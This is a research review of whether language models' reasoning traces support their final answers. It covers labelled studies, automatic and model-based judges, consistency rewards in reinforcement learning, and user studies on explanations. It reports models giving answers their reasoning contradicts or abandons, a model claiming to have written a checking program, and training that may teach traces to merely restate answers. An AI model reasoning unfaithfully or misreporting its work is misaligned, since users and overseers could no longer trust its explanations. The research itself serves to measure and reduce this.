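Right answers nearly always have a supporting explanation, with one exception among the oldest results. The share of wrong answers with a supporting explanation ranges from 41% to 92%. The drop from 80.0% to 41.1% between 2022 and 2026 is not good evidence of progress, because the models, questions and definitions all changed, and the closure figures for the newer models are close to the older ones for HotpotQA. Multiple-choice questions probably also raise the share, since a model can generate a direct argument for the wrong option it selected.

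### Automatic detectors tested on the same labels

Chu and colleagues used their labels to test whether three existing tools that check text against evidence would catch the 145 responses that were sound at every step but insufficient. RAGAS breaks a response into statements and reports the share that the evidence supports. VeriScore does the same with small factual claims. AlignScore compares each step with the passage that fits it best and averages the results. RAGAS and VeriScore ran on gpt-5.6-luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, while AlignScore uses a much older and smaller model.

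The study added two detectors that are not given the evidence. An alignment judge, also running on gpt-5.6-luna, uses the question and the trace to decide whether the trace addresses the right target. A closure judge applies the same kind of entailment test as *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, with the trace as the explanation, and outputs a probability.

Each detector gives a score, and someone has to choose the score below which it raises an alarm. Chu and colleagues set that threshold so that each detector flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 responses with all three links intact. The percentages of bad responses it then caught were:

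| Detector | All 145 sound but insufficient | Path deviation (51) | Incomplete reasoning (25) | Answer decoupling (69) | Unsound steps (539) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 8.7 | 40.8 |
| VeriScore | 9.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 39.5 |
| AlignScore | 6.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Alignment judge | 42.1 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 17.4 | 51.8 |
| Closure judge | 42.8 | 13.7 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 13.7 |

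The evidence checkers caught at most 11.0% of the sound but insufficient responses, compared with about 5% for random flagging. RAGAS and VeriScore did much better on unsound steps, the kind of failure they check for.

The film-director response shows why checking claims against sources misses these failures. The evidence supports every step, and AlignScore checks only the steps, so the wrong answer does not affect the score. RAGAS and VeriScore also check the answer, but they count it as one claim among several, even though it is what the user asked for. If RAGAS splits the response into its five steps and its answer, five of the six statements are supported and the score is 0.83. Good responses averaged only 0.92, and enough of them scored lower that one unsupported statement could go unnoticed.

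With path deviation, even the final answer may be true. If someone asks where an author was born and the trace arrives at the correct place of death, a checker that compares each claim with the sources will find no error.

The closure judge caught 42.8% of the sound but insufficient responses overall. It caught 56.5% of the cases of answer decoupling, where the answer departs from what the trace established, and missed 30 of 69, although a human reader would find these cases easiest. The alignment judge caught 66.7% of path deviations. Each judge was weak on the type of failure the other is meant to catch, as one would hope if they measure different links.

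The entailment model would also raise false alarms quite often. It would catch about 62 of the 145 bad responses (42.8%) but wrongly flag up to 95 good ones (5%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 42.8% runs from 33.8% to 51.6%. The result held up when Chu and colleagues set the threshold on some questions and tested it on others. The entailment model dates from 2022, so the test is better evidence for the value of checking the right link than for how well a current model could check it. A much larger judge model in the same study, using the annotators' own guidelines, agreed with the annotators far more closely.

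### Frontier models and cited answers

The multi-hop study used models that are small by 2026 standards. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 237 step-by-step solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error in the reasoning, 24 had a correct answer but at least one false step, and 83 had a wrong answer. Thus 15.6% of the solutions with correct answers contained a false step.

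Chu and colleagues found an unsound step in 539 of the smaller models' responses to multi-hop questions. Of those responses, 352 had incorrect answers, so 187 of the 2,114 correct responses, or about 8.8%, contained an unsound step. The physics questions are much harder and their solutions may have more steps to get wrong, so the comparison does not suggest that frontier models reason less carefully.

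Even experts found it difficult to find the errors. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately labelled all 237 after debating them. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time, but when both sets marked a false step, it was the same step only about half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which labels came from the physicists and which came from the models. Those decisions determined 16 of the 24 cases in which a solution had a correct answer but a false step.

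Yeadon and colleagues labelled whether steps were true, which is closer to local soundness than to closure. All 83 wrong answers in their physics study came with a false step, whereas 132 of the 484 wrong answers in the multi-hop study came after steps that were all sound. This might mean that frontier models rarely depart from sound reasoning in their final answers, but the difference could also come from the labelling. The physics labels also count a false claim about the solution's own earlier reasoning as an error, so an answer that contradicted the steps before it could have been labelled as a false step.

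Capable models at least occasionally give answers that their explanations don't support. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes a puzzle in which adding a letter to the name of a European country and rearranging the result gives the surname of a Turing Award winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended its reasoning on a wrong answer and then submitted a correct one. It also claimed to have written a program to check. The displayed reasoning reads like a running summary, with headings such as "Outlining Potential Approaches", so the mismatch may have arisen in the summary rather than in the model's full reasoning. Readers have no other explanation to consult, so the effect on them is the same in either case.

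A larger annotation effort, *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), covers 1,440 multi-hop responses from six models. Annotators recorded how many hops each model took, whether it covered the necessary ones, whether it continued longer than needed, and which type of reasoning error it made. These labels help explain why a trace went wrong, but they do not show whether the trace supported its answer.

For answers with citations, annotators have mostly checked whether the cited source supports the claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them before dividing up the rest. Such claims are hard to judge partly because some are overstated, meaning that the source supports only a weaker version of the claim. GPT-5.2, applying a strict rule on overstatement, rejected 12 claims that one of the annotators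 had accepted.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar check of responses to 30 user prompts, in which three of its authors compared each cited passage with the sources the system had retrieved. Labels like these can establish that every sentence in an answer has a source, but, like RAGAS and VeriScore, they don't show whether those sentences support the answer's conclusion.

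Long research reports add another difficulty because one model may write from notes that other models prepared. Under the guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators decide whether each sentence is faithful to those notes and cites them correctly. They judge the sentence only against the notes and their citations, so if a note misstates a web page and the report repeats the mistake accurately, the sentence counts as faithful.

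## Language models as judges of consistency, in testing and in training

Labelling a few thousand explanations by hand takes several people a lot of time, so larger studies use a language model instead. Chu and colleagues needed labels for 31,176 responses from models they had trained. *CORA*, which studies models that reason about images, covers about 719,000 responses from the training stage alone.

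### How verdicts become a rate

The prompt for a model judge contains the reasoning trace, the submitted answer, rules, usually the question, and sometimes a few solved examples. The judge replies in a fixed format so that a program can count the verdicts. In *CORA*, the judge, GPT-5, copies out the trace's conclusion and the submitted answer, then writes "Yes" if they match, "No" if they differ, or "None" if the trace contains no definite answer. On test questions, the prompt leaves out the correct answer and includes an instruction not to guess it.

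Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, turn such verdicts into a consistency rate:

consistency rate = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[judge(trace, answer) = "consistent"]

D is the set of test questions, the sum runs over all of them, and 1[…] is 1 if the verdict is "consistent" and 0 otherwise. *CORA* measures the opposite:

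inconsistency rate = N_incons / N_valid

N_valid is the number of responses with a trace and an answer that can be extracted and evaluated, and N_incons is the number of those with the verdict "No" or "None". Because both verdicts count as inconsistent, a model whose answers contradict its reasoning can have the same rate as one whose reasoning never reaches a conclusion.

An inconsistency rate may depend a lot on which responses are counted. In *CORA*'s main results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on answers alone has an inconsistency rate of 15.8% on MathVision, a set of maths questions with images. But a breakdown of the same model's responses by correctness puts 60.7% in the two inconsistent groups. The two figures would be compatible if the breakdown counted responses with no extractable answer as inconsistent and the main rate excluded them. On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, the two figures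 nearly agree (16.3% and 16.5%).

### What judges' instructions count as consistent

Suppose a model is asked what currency people use where Billy Giles died, and its trace reads "Giles died in Paris, so the answer is the euro." Giles died in Belfast, but a judge that follows *CORA*'s instructions would judge this trace consistent with the answer "euro", because it only compares the trace's conclusion with the answer. Chu and colleagues' closure judge also takes the trace's claims as given, as a measure of consistency should.

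The instructions differ more in how they treat gaps in reasoning. If the trace reads "Giles died in Belfast, so the answer is pound sterling", *CORA*'s judge would again find matching conclusions. The judge in *SAIL-RL*, a version of Gemini, should fail the trace, because its instructions say a trace must not rely on unstated information or make unsupported leaps. *CORA*'s definition of inconsistency includes reasoning that gives no substantive evidence for the answer, but under its prompt the judge catches this only when the trace states no conclusion.

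If the trace stops at "Giles died in Belfast", *CORA* counts the response as inconsistent. The judge in *Escape the Language Prior*, which concerns questions about audio, might pass it unless the text was visibly cut off. If there is no trace, the judge in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* has to answer "yes", while *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* counts the response as inconsistent.

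*Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, published in July 2026, sorts inconsistent responses into six types. The judge checks for them in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. Two of them concern how the answer departs from the reasoning:

- In a reasoning reversal, the reasoning ends by pointing one way and the answer goes another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to say which stage of its development a piece of build-system code probably came from. It first favoured pretraining, ended up favouring evaluation, and answered pretraining.
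- In reasoning abandonment, the reasoning raises specific considerations that the answer ignores. The model gpt-oss-120b had to advise on faster drilling that might kill organisms. It reasoned that it could discuss the ethics and recommend the planetary protection guidelines, but replied only that it could not help.

The drilling case is debatable, because in the same reasoning the model also decided to refuse briefly, and it did. A judge that looked only for contradictions would probably have passed it.

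Across three models and five sets of AI safety tests, the share of inconsistent responses ranged from 0% to 26%. Most of the flagged responses had no real reasoning, or too little to have plausibly produced the answer, and only a minority were cases of reversal or abandonment. The 26% was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose users see only a summary of its reasoning, so the reasoning itself may have been fuller than it looked.

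These rules differ so much that rates from different studies are not comparable. Comparing rates within a study is more informative if the judge and the prompt stay the same.

### How well judges agree with people

Chu and colleagues tested their judge most thoroughly. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, the annotators' guidelines and had it label the 2,598 responses from their human study. It matched the final human closure label on 99.35% of them. Closure rarely fails, so a judge that passed every response would have matched about 95%. But the published figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol found 127 of the 134 failures and wrongly flagged only 10 other responses.

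The judge detected failures better when it reasoned more. Its F1, averaged across five kinds of label, was 0.962 at the highest reasoning setting tested and 0.897 at the lowest.

Chu and colleagues then had people check 360 responses from their fine-tuned models. The judge found 31 of 32 closure failures, with one false alarm, but missed 14 of the 35 responses that contained an unsound step. On the original models' responses, it had instead been slightly too strict about soundness. One possible reason for the change is that GPT-5.6 Sol had also written and verified the training data, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to write the kind of step it accepts.

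*FACT-E* describes a related problem, the tendency of language models to approve their own output. To counter this, it keeps the first steps of a trace and has the model write a second continuation with a deliberate error. The judge then compares the two continuations. Since the same model wrote both, the judge should not favour either for its familiar style. The comparison checks the links between steps rather than the link from the trace to the answer.

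Other judges have had less testing. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had human experts rate 50 responses per model on each of two benchmarks. The experts' consistency rates for these samples were 0.7 to 3.7 points higher than the judge's rates for the full benchmarks. Similar overall rates do not show that the judge and the experts agreed about individual responses.

For *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, the test was 60 labelled transcripts, many with an inconsistency inserted by hand. The three candidate judges differed widely:

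| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Opus flagged 71% of the inconsistent transcripts and DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 39%. Replacing Opus with DeepSeek would therefore nearly halve the number of inconsistencies found, even if the models under test stayed the same. Even Opus had a recall of only 0.75 for reversals and 0.62 for abandonment.

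### Why rewarding only the answer leaves the reasoning free

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For questions with known answers, the simplest score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, often with a small bonus for correct formatting. Huang and colleagues and *CORA* both study a common method called GRPO, which samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

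Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage makes the whole response more likely, including its reasoning, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model gives four responses when asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The correct answer is *Moonstruck*.

| Trace supports | Submitted answer | Reward | Advantage |
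|---|---|---|---|
| *Moonstruck* | *Moonstruck* | 1 | +1 |
| *Please Give* | *Moonstruck* | 1 | +1 |
| *Moonstruck* | *Please Give* | 0 | −1 |
| *Please Give* | *Please Give* | 0 | −1 |

Training encourages the first two responses equally, even though the second response's trace contradicts its answer. It also discourages the third response's sound trace as strongly as the fourth response's mistaken one.

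This reward favours consistency only to the extent that following the trace helps the model answer correctly. If a model can often pick the right option directly from an image, or from a pattern in how the options are written, it gains little by making its trace agree with its answer.

### What happened to consistency under answer-only training

Huang and colleagues measured consistency before and after such training. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads text, images and video, after it had already learned from written examples of reasoning. They then trained one copy with GRPO on answers alone and another with a consistency reward of their own. MathVista consists of maths questions with images, and MMVU of questions about videos on specialist subjects. The percentages of consistent responses were:

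| Model | MathVista, judge | MathVista, experts | MMVU, judge | MMVU, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 88 | 82.3 | 86 |
| After answer-only training | 81.3 | 82 | 79.7 | 82 |
| After training with the consistency reward | 87.5 | 90 | 82.8 | 86 |

In the judge's ratings, answer-only training lowered consistency by 3.9 points on MathVista and 2.6 on MMVU. But 14.8% of responses on MathVista and 17.7% on MMVU were inconsistent before that training, so most of the inconsistency did not come from reinforcement learning. Consistency also fell in the experts' ratings, but only by three responses out of 50 on MathVista and two out of 50 on MMVU.

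*CORA* covers four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on five image benchmarks. After answer-only training, inconsistency rates ranged from 8.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a test of visual perception to 100% for Qwen2-VL-2B on PuzzleVQA. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, the highest rate was 30.2%. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often increased. These comparisons use the model after answer-only training as the baseline, so the rates do not show how inconsistent the models were before that training.

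Traces that name no answer also count as inconsistent, and *CORA* suggests that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning. The smallest model therefore probably didn't contradict itself every time, despite its 100% rate.

The two studies had opposite results on whether the reasoning or the answer is usually right when they conflict. In *CORA*, the submitted answer was correct more often than the answer the trace implied. On PuzzleVQA, for example, 78% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistent responses had a correct answer. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for Video-R1-7B, another model trained by reinforcement learning. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a correct answer.

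Each finding could be true for its own task. The models in *CORA* were trained for two rounds on generated puzzles of the same kind as those in the test, and may have learned to recognise answers without working them out in writing. On multiple-choice questions about videos, a model can reach the right option in its reasoning and then give the wrong letter.

Huang and colleagues also shuffled the answer options, gave the model its original trace again, and checked whether it chose the same answer. Before reinforcement learning, it did so for only 31.4% of MMVU questions and 5.9% of questions in another video benchmark, TempCompass. They attribute the low scores to traces that end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". But a model that picks C again after the shuffle is following its trace, even if C now labels a different answer, so a low score does not show that the model ignored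 its reasoning. After answer-only training, the MMVU score rose to 49.8%, even though the judge's consistency rate fell.

Most of the evidence on this kind of training comes from fairly small models answering questions about images, audio and, to a lesser extent, video. It may not apply to text questions such as those in HotpotQA, where a model can quote the facts it relies on instead of having to describe a picture correctly.

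### Rewarding consistency

Huang and colleagues built their consistency reward from the same shuffling test. During training, the model answers, sees the options in a new order with its own trace, and answers again. The bonus for the original response is:

- 1 if both answers are correct
- 0.9 if exactly one is correct
- 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice
- 0 if it gives two different wrong answers

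A sound trace followed by a mistake can therefore still earn 0.9. Average accuracy rose from 61.5% with answer-only training to 63.7% on three video benchmarks, and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two maths benchmarks. In a separate comparison on video data, the second answer increased training time by about a quarter.

The gain in accuracy does not seem to depend much on rewarding agreement. When Huang and colleagues raised the 0.9 reward to 1, so that two correct answers earned no more than one correct answer, MMVU accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 65.6% at the best setting and 60.8% with answer-only training. Most of the improvement may come from giving the trace a second chance to produce the right answer.

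*CORA* uses a small text classifier as the judge during training, because calling a large model for every response would be slow and expensive. The classifier takes the question and the trace, and estimates the probability that they entail the statement "The final answer is: [answer]". *CORA* trained it on GPT-5's verdicts, and it matched them on 87.3% of held-out examples. On maths, it caught only 75.7% of the responses that GPT-5 had labelled inconsistent. Both figures measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people.

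The training then calculates separate advantages for the answer and for consistency, and adds them with weights. With the weights *CORA* used for maths, 1 for the answer and 0.5 for consistency, and a perfect classifier, the four film responses would score +1.5, +0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The consistent correct response now scores highest, but the consistent wrong response scores higher than the one whose sound trace was followed by a different, wrong answer.

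Inconsistency fell in 17 of *CORA*'s 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose in 15. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, by 0.5 to 4.0 points. That model's inconsistency rate fell from 16.3% to 3.4% on PuzzleVQA and from 15.8% to 8.3% on MathVision.

A model's accuracy can improve without its responses becoming consistent. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on PuzzleVQA rose from 51.1% to 63.4%, but 99.9% of its responses were still inconsistent.

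Rewarding consistency too heavily can reduce accuracy. When the researchers added the two rewards together before calculating a single advantage, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency rate on PuzzleVQA fell further, to 0.6%, but accuracy dropped below that of answer-only training on three of the five benchmarks. They suggest that late in training, the responses in a group often have equally good answers but different consistency scores, so consistency determines most of the advantage.

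Using GPT-4o-mini as the reward judge had a similar effect on the visual perception test. The inconsistency rate was lower than with the small classifier (5.9% against 7.4%), but accuracy was also lower (75.3% against 78.2%), and more responses gave a wrong answer with reasoning that supported it.

*SAIL-RL* rewards consistency only when the answer is correct. Its judge scores the reasoning 0 or 1 on each of coherent logic, factual grounding and consistency with the answer, and the average of the three is multiplied by the score for a correct answer. When the answer is right and the model has correctly decided whether the question needs reasoning, passing the consistency check adds 0.3 to the reward, which has a maximum of 1. Compared with rewarding answers alone, the three checks together raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four reasoning benchmarks, but this comparison does not isolate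 the effect of the consistency check.

#### Does the reasoning start to restate the answer?

*CORA*'s reward creates an incentive for models to restate their answers, since a good entailment classifier should give the maximum score to a trace that only states the answer.

One published example asks whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. After answer-only training, the model wrote that the cone looked smaller and was therefore farther away, concluded that the trailer was closer, and then correctly answered "traffic cone". After training with the consistency reward, it again wrote that the cone looked smaller, but it also wrote that the trailer was farther back and concluded that the cone's size and position suggested it was closer. The conclusion now matches the answer, but the cone's size still doesn't explain the answer.

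One example cannot show how common this is, and neither can *CORA*'s inconsistency rate, because its judge only compares conclusions. Researchers could test this better by comparing explanations before and after training with a score such as REV, which measures what an explanation adds beyond a restated answer. *SAIL-RL*'s ban on unsupported leaps should reduce the reward for merely restating the answer, if its judge applies the rule.

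#### Inconsistency as a warning of a wrong answer

According to Chu and colleagues, RACE (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the consistency of reasoning and answers together to detect hallucinations in large reasoning models. Checking only the link from trace to answer would not be enough, because most of the wrong answers in Chu and colleagues' human study had closure, meaning that the trace led to the answer.

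Training for consistency can make inconsistent reasoning a rarer warning of a wrong answer. With answer-only training, 14.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers on PuzzleVQA came with inconsistent reasoning. With *CORA*'s reward, the share fell to 4.0%, but the model gave almost as many wrong answers as before. When the reasoning supports a wrong answer, a user has to find the mistake in the reasoning itself.

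### E-Closure

Chu and colleagues propose E-Closure, a training method for text questions. It changes the evidence, the question or the trace, and trains the model to change whatever depends on the changed part. It does not use a judge's score as a reward.

In their illustration, a question asks for the country where the author of a book was born. The evidence says that Ada wrote it and was born in Paris, France, so the trace leads to France. GPT-5.6 Sol writes two altered versions:

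- The evidence now says Ada was born in Berlin, Germany. The trace has to change at that step and lead to Germany.
- The question now asks for the city. The evidence stays the same, but the trace has to pursue the city and lead to Paris.

The model learns to write all three responses. Extra terms in the training objective then cover three links: from the evidence to the first step it affects, from the question to the whole trace, and from the trace to the answer. Let ℓ(z | u) be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to output z given input u. If u and z are the original input and output, and u′ and z′ are the altered ones, the two margins are

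Δ₁ = ℓ(z | u) − ℓ(z′ | u)

Δ₂ = ℓ(z′ | u′) − ℓ(z | u′).

Training penalises the model unless both margins are well above 0.5. A model that always prefers "France" can meet this requirement for the first margin but not the second. The answer has its own margins because it is much shorter than the trace, so a score for the whole response could improve a lot without the answer changing.

While the model is being trained to base its answer on the trace, it still sees the original question and evidence. It has to prefer "Germany" after a trace that places Ada's birth in Berlin, even though the evidence places it in Paris. It thus learns to follow the trace whether or not the trace is true.

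Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the three models from their human study on 2,566 source questions and tested them on the study's 866 questions. They compared E-Closure with three other kinds of fine-tuning: on correct responses only, on correct and altered responses, and on correct and altered responses with preferences between whole responses. The percentages in the table are based on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels. A reliable trace has sound steps and is sufficient, and the gap rate is the share of responses with sound steps but an insufficient trace. Some averages come from adding up the published results for each model and dataset.

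| Fine-tuning | Correct answers | Sufficient | Reliable | Gap rate | Sufficient, MuSiQue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 86.8 | 70.0 | 5.4 | 72.3 |
| Correct responses | 87.8 | 85.5 | 81.9 | 10.7 | 64.0 |
| Correct and altered responses | 88.7 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 10.4 | 65.5 |
| Whole-response preferences | 90.5 | 84.9 | 81.2 | 11.6 | 60.1 |
| E-Closure | 92.8 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 6.2 | 77.2 |

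The three other methods made answers more accurate but traces slightly less sufficient. Sufficiency fell by no more than 2 points on average, but by 7 to 12 on MuSiQue. This is the closest text counterpart to the findings on answer-only reinforcement learning, but here sufficiency fell even though the models learned from complete responses with good reasoning.

E-Closure improved both, with 92.8% correct answers and 89.0% reliable traces. Its gap rate of 6.2% is still higher than the original models' 5.4%. That comparison slightly disadvantages E-Closure, because only responses whose steps are all sound can count towards the gap, and the original models produced far fewer of these on MuSiQue. The rise in sufficiency from 86.8% to 91.5% is a clearer sign of improvement.

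Chu and colleagues also swapped in altered traces for questions the models had not trained on, and checked whether the preferred answer changed with the trace. It always did with E-Closure, but only about 30% of the time with whole-response preferences, probably because that method trains the model to reject a response that conflicts with the evidence. E-Closure trains for the behaviour being tested, which makes its perfect score less surprising.

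It is less clear which part of the method improves closure. Removing the margins for the link from trace to answer lowered Qwen3-8B's closure rate from 95.0% to 93.9%, which could be due to chance. Removing the margins for the link from question to trace lowered it more, to 92.5%.

E-Closure had a smaller lead in the human check of 360 responses, 90 per method, all from a single training run for each model. People judged 76 of E-Closure's traces reliable, compared with 74 for fine-tuning on correct responses, 70 with altered responses added and 73 with whole-response preferences. Only the lead over the method with altered responses added was statistically clear. For sufficiency, the counts were 82 for E-Closure and 77 to 79 for the others.

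## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge answers

Consistency matters to users if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Schuff et al. (2020) tested whether it does, using three of the systems they had scored on FARM and LocA.

### The 2020 user study

Forty people took part, split into four groups. The first three groups saw answers and explanations from the original 2019 system, Select and Forget, and the system with the coupling regulariser, respectively. The fourth saw the human reference answers and explanations. Each person saw the same 25 HotpotQA questions in random order and judged whether each answer was correct.

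Schuff and colleagues decided by hand which answers were correct. They discarded responses that took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes, and those from people who already knew the answer. This removed 12.1% of the responses and left about 880, or roughly 220 per condition.

People judged both modified systems more accurately than the original:

| | Original system | Regulariser | Select and Forget |
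|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, change from original | – | +10.79 | +9.17 |
| Wrong answers accepted, change from original | – | −6.43 | −9.25 |
| Overestimation of the system's accuracy | +2.93 | +0.87 | −6.40 |

The paper gives all these figures as percentages, which leaves it unclear whether a fall of 6.43% means 6.43 percentage points or a relative change. The figures themselves settle this. Let FP be the share of all responses in which someone accepted a wrong answer, and FN the share in which someone rejected a right one. Then

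correct judgements = 1 − FP − FN

overestimation = FP − FN.

The second line holds because overestimation is the share of answers people accepted minus the share that were right. Right answers that people accepted count in both shares, so they cancel.

The changes are percentage points of all responses, which can be checked against the reported overestimation (false positives minus false negatives). With the regulariser, correct judgements rose by 10.79 and false positives fell by 6.43, so false negatives must have fallen by 4.36. Overestimation should then fall by 2.07, and the reported fall, from 2.93 to 0.87, is 2.06. For Select and Forget, the same calculation gives a 0.08 rise in false negatives and a 9.33 fall in overestimation, which is exactly the reported fall.

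The calculation also shows that with Select and Forget, people accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, while with the regulariser they made fewer mistakes of both kinds. People underestimated the accuracy of Select and Forget by 6.4 points, which Schuff and colleagues consider preferable to overestimation in high-risk settings such as medicine.

These effects are large, but each group had only about ten people, and the paper reports no significance test for the differences. Each person made about a tenth of their group's judgements, so one person whose accuracy was 30 points below the others' would have lowered the group's average by about 3 points.

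The systems also gave different answers, and FP depends on how many wrong answers people saw. If people accept half of all wrong answers, a system with one fewer wrong answer among the 25 would have an FP 2 points lower, even if its explanations were no better. Select and Forget was slightly less accurate than the original system over the whole development set, but the two may have compared differently on these 25 questions. The reference condition had an FP of zero because it contained no wrong answers to accept, so that score is little evidence of how well the reference explanations expose mistakes.

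### Do FARM and LocA predict what people do?

Schuff and colleagues conclude that FARM and LocA predict user behaviour better than F1 does. They ranked the systems by 19 automatic scores and by 10 measures of what people did, then looked for pairs of rankings that were identical or exactly reversed. The rankings cover only three systems, because the reference condition has no model to rerun and so no FARM score.

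| Ranked by | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's correct judgements | Regulariser | Select and Forget | Original |
| Fewest wrong answers accepted | Select and Forget | Regulariser | Original |
| FARM(4) and LocA | Select and Forget | Regulariser | Original |
| FARM(1) | Regulariser | Select and Forget | Original |
| Recall of the reference facts | Regulariser | Select and Forget | Original |
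| Joint F1 | Original | Select and Forget | Regulariser |
| Answer F1 | Original | Regulariser | Select and Forget |

FARM(4) and LocA match the ranking by wrong answers accepted, but not the ranking by correct judgements. FARM(1), which removes only one fact, matches the ranking by correct judgements, but so does recall of the reference facts, one of the standard scores that FARM was supposed to improve on. People did better with both modified systems than with the original, so any score that puts the original last will agree perfectly with one of the two human rankings.

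Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings have a one in six chance of being identical and a one in six chance of being exactly reversed. By chance, about a third of the 190 pairs of rankings should be identical or exactly reversed. The published table marks 62 such pairs, or 33%. The pairs overlap too much for this to be a proper test, but it gives no sign of more agreement than chance would produce.

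The correlations are no more informative. Correct judgements have a correlation of 0.93 with FARM(4), 0.92 with LocA and −0.97 with joint F1. These values would be impressive across 30 systems, but there are only three here, and with three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, a correlation beyond ±0.9 occurs about 29% of the time. Answer F1 also has a correlation of 0.99 with overestimation, which, taken at face value, would mean that systems with more accurate answers lead users to overestimate them more.

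People in the study were least accurate at judging answers from the system with the highest joint F1, so joint F1 is not always a reliable way to choose a system. But the study can't show that choosing by FARM or LocA would work better for other systems.

It also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of the explanations was better than none.

### Explanations copied from Wikipedia

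*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) included such a group. The researchers took questions that people had typed into Google and had a system answer them from Wikipedia. They hired 75 workers for each of seven conditions and gave each worker 40 questions, half of which the system had answered wrongly. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for rejecting an answer.

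Workers who heard only the answer judged it correctly 57.2% of the time. This rose to 68.1% when they also heard the system's confidence, such as "37 percent", and to 75.6% when they heard both the confidence and the sentence that contained the answer. Hearing the whole passage instead of the sentence helped less (70.4%), probably because 30 to 40 seconds of speech is hard to keep in mind. On a screen, people did at least as well with the passage (77.6%) as with the sentence (74.7%).

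The explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Workers accepted 40% of wrong answers when they heard the confidence alone, 34% when they also heard the sentence, and 30% when they read the passage. The difference between 40% and 30% may partly come from reading rather than listening, because nobody tested the confidence alone on a screen.

The choice of questions favoured the explanations. González and colleagues removed questions where the system was right but its passage did not support the answer. Right answers therefore always came with a supporting passage, while wrong answers usually came with a real Wikipedia passage that did not support them. This meant workers could identify wrong answers by checking whether the passage supported the answer.

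Workers often failed to notice when an explanation did not support the answer. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. Many workers accepted this answer, although the sentence does not mention adoptive parents and the correct answer is Saint William of Perth. González and colleagues examined cases where workers were frequently misled, and in 60–65% of them the explanation merely made the answer seem plausible.

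In most of the others, words from the question also appeared in the explanation. For example, the system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams, and quoted a sentence in which 30 teams play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each. This explanation contradicts the answer, and a worker who read to the end could have corrected the answer. Both examples would have received full credit under LocA.

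These workers could assume the quoted text was true and only had to judge whether it supported the answer. When an explanation supports a wrong answer, readers have to find the error in the explanation itself, and if they can't check its claims, it may persuade them that the answer is right.

### When readers can check the premises

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that a consistent explanation can expose a wrong answer. A QED explanation marks the sentence that is supposed to imply the answer, and links phrases in the question to phrases in that sentence that refer to the same thing. In the experiment, people wrote the explanations by hand, and for a wrong answer they marked the links that would have to hold if the answer were right. One explanation linked the White House to the State Capitol Building as if they were the same place. This explanation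 supports the wrong answer, but only through a premise that a reader can see is false.

The 354 raters each judged about 41 answers, and all of them could read the full passage. One group saw only the answer highlighted, another also saw the supporting sentence highlighted, and another saw the whole QED explanation. The percentages they judged correctly were:

| Highlighting | Right answers | Wrong answers |
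|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90.4 | 44.3 |
| Answer and sentence | 92.4 | 47.1 |
| Full QED explanation | 90.6 | 49.7 |

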